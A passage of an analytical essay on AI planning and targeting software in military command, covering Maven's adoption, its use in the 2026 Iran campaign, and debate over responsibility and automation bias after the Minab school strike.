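A reviewer would have to catch about 97 percent of the staff's invalid plans for the staff to do as well as the software does without review. On these figures, automation bias would matter less than the quality of the plans. A navy that insisted on human planning because its officers could understand the plans would have more of them fail.

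The figures should not be taken too literally, because the human score came from people working outside their training and the 97 percent came from the best of seven systems. The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors, because a mistake in one program can mislead a whole fleet at once, whereas separate staffs make different mistakes.

A commander should sometimes refuse a valid plan. The graders asked whether a plan was viable and tactically sound, not whether carrying it out was worth destroying a village. The comparison strongly supports letting software draft plans and check them for mistakes such as a missile out of range, but it gives little support for letting software decide how much harm is acceptable, because DASH 3 did not compare people and machines on that.

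### Tactical decisions with strategic effects

James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that using the software only for small tactical decisions, and leaving the important ones to people, will not contain its effects. He also argues that automation makes human judgement more important throughout the chain of command.

Johnson starts from orientation, the part of Boyd's cycle in which people use experience, culture and new information to interpret what they observe. He thinks machines do this badly in war, where data is often scarce or false and the enemy reacts to the machines' predictions. He also argues that war is non-linear, so a small event can have very large consequences. Once people at every level rely on machine predictions, the boundary between predicting and judging blurs, and nobody can be sure that a tactical recommendation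 will have only tactical effects.

Suppose the software plans a pursuit of six fast boats, and a frigate captain approves it because it is quick and safe. The boats flee into a neutral neighbour's waters, where the frigate's helicopter sinks one, and the neighbour then closes its ports to the fleet. The plan was a sound way to sink boats, but the decision was also diplomatic. The captain, who had only a minute to decide, was the only person in a position to notice this.

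*Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, supports part of Johnson's case with the economic argument that good data and clear judgement become more valuable as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, because predictions are of little use without them. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* accepts that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but considers such cases rare in the military. Choosing a weapon that can reach a target fits that description much better than deciding whether to fight near a neutral coast.

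Johnson's claim that machines lack ethical leadership and an understanding of the commander's intentions is less secure, because planning software has improved greatly since he wrote. But his point about consequences holds even if the software is excellent at tactics. Suppose one tactical decision in a thousand has serious political effects. A commander who approves ten decisions a day will meet one of these about every hundred days, while one who approves 300 a day will meet one about every three days and have far less time to recognise it.

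This is a serious problem for the model, because it requires more judgement while leaving less time for it. The sensible response is to sort decisions by their possible consequences, not by their size or the officer's rank. A navy could let the software plan any number of fuel deliveries but require a slower review for anything near a border or a village, however minor the target.

### Who is responsible

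Commanders are responsible for the result, and weak review makes that responsibility harder to assign. Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong will our leaders know* warns of a force in which no one fully claims accountability for the machine's errors. The officer who approved the plan can say the software recommended it, and the programmers can reply that a person approved it. The admiral may never have heard of the filter that removed the safer option.

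Making the approving officer responsible for everything would be simple but often unfair. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify its targets. What an officer can feasibly do depends on the time available and the information on the screen. If a headquarters sends an officer 180 targets an hour, the officer has 20 seconds for each, and whoever set that pace bears much of the responsibility for a careless approval.

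Johnson argues that judgement matters more as tactical decisions become automatic. If so, responsibility should extend to the people who exercise judgement before an operation begins. A named officer could sign for the risk limits in the filter, the confidence required to mark a target, and the number of tasks one commander may review at once. The commander would still answer for setting the task and for accepting a risk the plan made clear. The software would have to record which plans it showed, which it discarded and why, so that an investigator could tell whether an error lay in the commander's approval or in the settings.

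Stricter rules could also limit how much depends on any one officer's judgement. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a strike based on a system's recommendation is illegal if the expected harm to civilians exceeds a fixed threshold. Another option they suggest is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. An officer with 20 seconds to decide could apply a fixed threshold more easily than a general duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Shereshevsky recognises that the enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians, and that someone would still have to decide what counts as a high-value target.

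## What armed forces have adopted

By late 2026, American forces were widely using software that finds targets and suggests which unit should strike each one. The other parts of human command with machine control were being tested, were included in budget requests, or did not appear in officials' accounts of how their systems work. Most of the evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's data and targeting platform.

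### What people do with Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes Palantir's platform, which combines more than 150 data sources. On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon system and munition for each target.

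The recommender is the part of Maven most like a machine control system, but it starts from a target, whereas Clark and colleagues' design starts from a task. If an admiral asks for a safe channel through the strait, a machine control system could propose minehunters, decoys or jamming, while a recommender that starts with a missile launcher can only propose ways to hit it.

The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said in March 2026 that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. An American army corps reportedly used Maven and about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse, 2025) attributes that result to experiments. The result measures how many targets the staff could process, not how many they got right.

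Many people use Maven for work other than strikes. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, put programmers beside its operations staff when the war with Iran began. They built about 33 small applications in two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One picked out the diplomatic cables likely to affect the command's flights and bases. Another summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people several hours. These tools help with data overload but do not propose a plan.

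Staff at U.S. European Command, where Quinn and colleagues work, made a digital version of the decision support matrix, a table of the conditions for a choice the commander expects to face. In the strait, one line might read, "If the enemy moves launchers to the headland and both destroyers have refuelled, decide whether to strike." Officers used to track these conditions by hand in PowerPoint. The software now checks them against live data and makes recommendations, but people still have to identify the decision in advance.

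### Users, money and NATO

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He attributed much of the demand to the Iran war. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves; an earlier licence had covered only some of them. The Corps has also replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, Terrill reports. The user count is therefore a poor measure of machine control, since it may include Marines filing routine reports as well as officers choosing weapons.

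The Pentagon awarded a $480 million contract for Maven in May 2024 and raised its ceiling to $1.3 billion a year later. The $13 billion figure in a Tom's Hardware headline is, according to the article itself, the Pentagon's whole budget line for artificial intelligence and autonomy. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a stable place in future budgets. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

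Maven also supports Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect units across the services. CJADC2 is a collection of programmes, and the services pay for much of it separately. The Army requested $3.8 billion for its Next-Generation Command and Control programme in fiscal year 2027, up 28 percent, according to *A Comprehensive Guide to the Army’s FY 2027 Budget Request* (Host, 2026). The Air Force requested $1.04 billion for the Advanced Battle Management System, compared with about $871 million the year before (ExecutiveBiz's *Beyond Aircraft & Missiles*). Congress can change both requests.

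NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025. It reached initial operating capability in 2026, and everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, can now use it. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, Colonel Arnel David, who leads the project, says that senior commanders support it but that many officers of his own rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint", which he calls dangerous. Some may simply dislike change, but McDowell and colleagues' defence of slow staff work suggests a better reason: officers who build a briefing by hand learn what is in it.

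*Coalition Operations*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that NATO adopted its Maven system unusually fast. The system gained full security approval in one year, while approval on American networks can take 18 months. CSET expects politics and bureaucracy to cause more trouble than technology. Some allied governments face domestic opposition to buying from Palantir, and several want systems under their own control.

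Planning software would also need to account for national caveats, the restrictions each government in a coalition puts on its own forces. Staffs have tracked these in what CSET calls "enormous spreadsheets". If one ally's frigate may escort tankers but not fire at targets ashore, a plan that assigns it to attack the launchers is unusable, even if the ship is well suited to the job.

### The war with Iran

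The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. Officials say American forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, later said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. If the official figures count the same things, they hit about 1,000 more over the next three days, or roughly 330 a day, which is close to the average of about 340 a day over all 38 days. The first day's total was therefore about three times that of a typical later day. Planners had time to prepare the first day's strikes before the war, so the 96-hour figure is a poor guide to how quickly people and software could find new targets once the fighting had started.

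"Used Maven to identify" is also vague. It could mean that the software found a launcher nobody knew about, or that an officer looked up a known headquarters on Maven's screen. The totals do not show how many targets the software found first, or how many of its suggestions people rejected.

Stanley told a Palantir conference that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said it also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action for the strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. By this account, Maven proposed plans in a real war, though only for individual strikes.

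Central Command, which ran the campaign, also used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, also relying on earlier reports, adds that Claude was built into Maven when it suggested the first day's roughly 1,000 targets. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

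The strikes did not end the war quickly. An Atlantic article, which Lebanon 24 summarises in Arabic, describes a nine-month war that had been at a standstill for months by October. President Trump insists the United States won. Either way, hitting 13,000 targets in 38 days was a feat of control, but it did not settle whether those were the right targets or what the campaign should achieve.

### The school in Minab

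On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll higher, at 168 children and 14 adults.

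The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains.

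Early accounts of the strike on an Iranian school played down the role of artificial intelligence. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and that the cause was probably human error (Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources.

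In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on artificial intelligence contributed to the attack. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. These accounts could be consistent. The wrong label came from people and their databases, but staff may have missed it because they assumed the software would catch it.

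Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also summarises Bloomberg's investigation, says that Maven helped staff do much of the target preparation in minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that look for civilians near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

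| Question | Answer so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | The United States | Fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, although the Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces |
| Why was it a target? | An old record listed it as a military site | Several news investigations citing officials |
| Did software decide to attack it? | Nothing published shows this | Central Command says people made the final decisions |
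| Did reliance on software contribute? | Investigators reportedly found that it did | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
| Would a slower review have saved the school? | Probably, if someone had checked recent images | Inference from the visible changes at the site |

The official findings that could establish what part AI played in the strike remain secret. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. In October, advisers to the defence secretary were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, while the Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing. According to Lebanon 24's summary of the Atlantic article, the report was still unpublished after the elections. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its published conclusion does not explain what the software did.

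In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) rejects the idea that the software is to blame. She cites two American strikes in Afghanistan: one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians after a misidentification. Armed forces can make such mistakes without Maven, but software can increase their number by letting a force strike more targets. If one record in 500 were dangerously out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about two such errors, and a list of 13,000 about 26.

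Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. It should help, provided that officers do not rely on it alone. Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposed targets are out of date. Officers who catch 90 percent of these would miss 0.5 on average. If they stopped checking and relied on software that catches 80 percent, it would miss one, twice as many as the officers would have. If they kept checking, and their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, only 0.1 would get through.

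### Better control, but not better command

In their 2025 article, written in a personal capacity before the war, Quinn and colleagues argued that the Pentagon had modernised control and neglected command. They examined CJADC2's predecessor, as well as the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System and similar Army and Navy projects, and found that these mostly improved one activity, connecting sensors to weapons.

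A decision to strike depends on a few conditions, such as legal approval and a suitable weapon, while a decision to land troops or commit a reserve can depend on hundreds and limits what other commanders can do afterwards. In the strait, software that chooses a missile for each launcher does not help the admiral decide whether to risk the last two minehunters this week or keep them for next week.

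The remedy that Quinn and colleagues propose also partly concerns control. They want software to issue follow-on orders, task subordinate units and adjust supply plans once a commander has approved a course of action. Clark and colleagues expect a mature machine control system to do much the same. Quinn and colleagues also want the software to generate and evaluate courses of action, which would affect command more directly, but this was still a goal in 2025. They have an interest in its adoption, because they built their headquarters' system on Maven and recommend that the Pentagon expand such software.

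Stanley has not answered the criticism directly, but he conceded part of it in September 2026. He said that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases", because the Pentagon is already very good at those. He considers it much worse at linking its data on supplies, logistics and procurement, which it would need to do for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. According to ExecutiveGov, he said that the Iran war had shown the need for a clearer view of munitions stocks. Better supply data would improve command as well as control, because a commander who knows that the missiles will run out in 60 days can decide which targets to leave alone.

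Clark and colleagues earlier criticized Project Maven for speeding up existing work without changing how anyone planned or fought. That criticism is less true now than in 2019, when Maven mainly interpreted images. The system now matches units to targets and drafts strike plans, and Stanley says its users rebuild their procedures around it. But European Command deliberately preserved its existing doctrine and procedures when it turned them into software, and the Iran campaign, as officials describe it, was a faster version of a familiar kind of air war. Maven has changed who does the staff work and how quickly they do it more than what commanders try to do to the enemy.

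### The concept compared with practice

| Part of the concept | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software that proposes plans | Fielded for individual strikes, on trial for larger operations |
| Task orders as the commander's interface | Tried in wargames, absent from officials' descriptions of Maven |
| A disaggregated force | Large budget request and a planned new command |
| Command relations that follow communications | Absent from officials' descriptions of Maven, though the Pentagon wants computers nearer the front |
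| Deliberate preservation of options | No evidence that it guides operations, though some tools could support it |

Trials of software for larger plans, such as the Air Force's DASH series and the Thunderforge project, gave the software a problem to solve, which is a step towards task orders. Officials' accounts of Maven describe people looking at data, selecting targets and reading summaries, but not a commander entering a task with its place, time, priority and acceptable risk. Some units may enter tasks this way without saying so in public. If not, programmers could add a form for it fairly easily, but the system would also need a way to turn a task such as "keep the channel open" into work for particular ships.

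The Pentagon is spending heavily on the pieces of a disaggregated force. The National Law Review's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* reports that the Trump administration requested nearly $55 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which supports uncrewed and autonomous systems, and that the defence secretary announced a new command for autonomous warfare. For comparison, Clark and colleagues assumed that their new units would cost about $100 billion over 16 years. However, buying many drones does not by itself make a force disaggregated in their sense. A navy that sent a thousand identical drones to wear down the enemy's defences would still be fighting by attrition, only with cheaper equipment. The Hudson Institute argued in 2021 that regional headquarters lacked the organisation and procedures to assemble forces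 in many different combinations shortly before a mission.

Command relations that follow communications would require software that still works when a unit loses contact with headquarters. Maven's main strength at European Command is that everyone can see the same live data, which is of little use to a captain whose links are down. Harper reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, told a conference in September that secure computing power was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, and that it wanted computers in containers close to the fighting. Congress had not yet approved the money. These computers would keep the software running, but somebody would still have to decide in advance which captain takes command of which ships.

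The official measures of success in Iran were targets struck and days taken, which fits the Hudson Institute's complaint that CJADC2 was designed to deliver fire efficiently. A force that wanted to preserve its options would also report what it had held back. European Command's decision matrix could help, because it shows a commander which choices are still ahead and what each depends on. But it covers only the choices the staff has already thought of, so it would not find the unexpected plans that Clark and colleagues want.

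### China, Ukraine and Britain

China's doctrine of system destruction warfare concerns an opponent's decisions, and does not show whether Chinese commanders set tasks for software to carry out. CNAS describes Chinese command as highly centralised, but that does not show it either. A centralised force could use planning software well at its main headquarters and still not let junior officers act on the software's proposals. It would then have machine control without the delegation that Clark and colleagues expect to go with it.

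In Ukraine, the better-documented division of work between person and machine is within a single weapon. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that every Ukrainian drone company interviewed leaves the final decision to strike to a person. One developer said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 percent. Those figures are too old to describe the current system. The Ukrainian practice is not machine control in Clark and colleagues' sense, because no software divides a task among several units.

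British forces have access to Maven through NATO, as do those of the other 31 members. In November 2026, at Oxford Brookes University, Colonel David led what Forces News calls the alliance's first AI wargaming experiment of its kind. Forces News reports no results and does not say whether the players set tasks for the software or only used it to follow the game.
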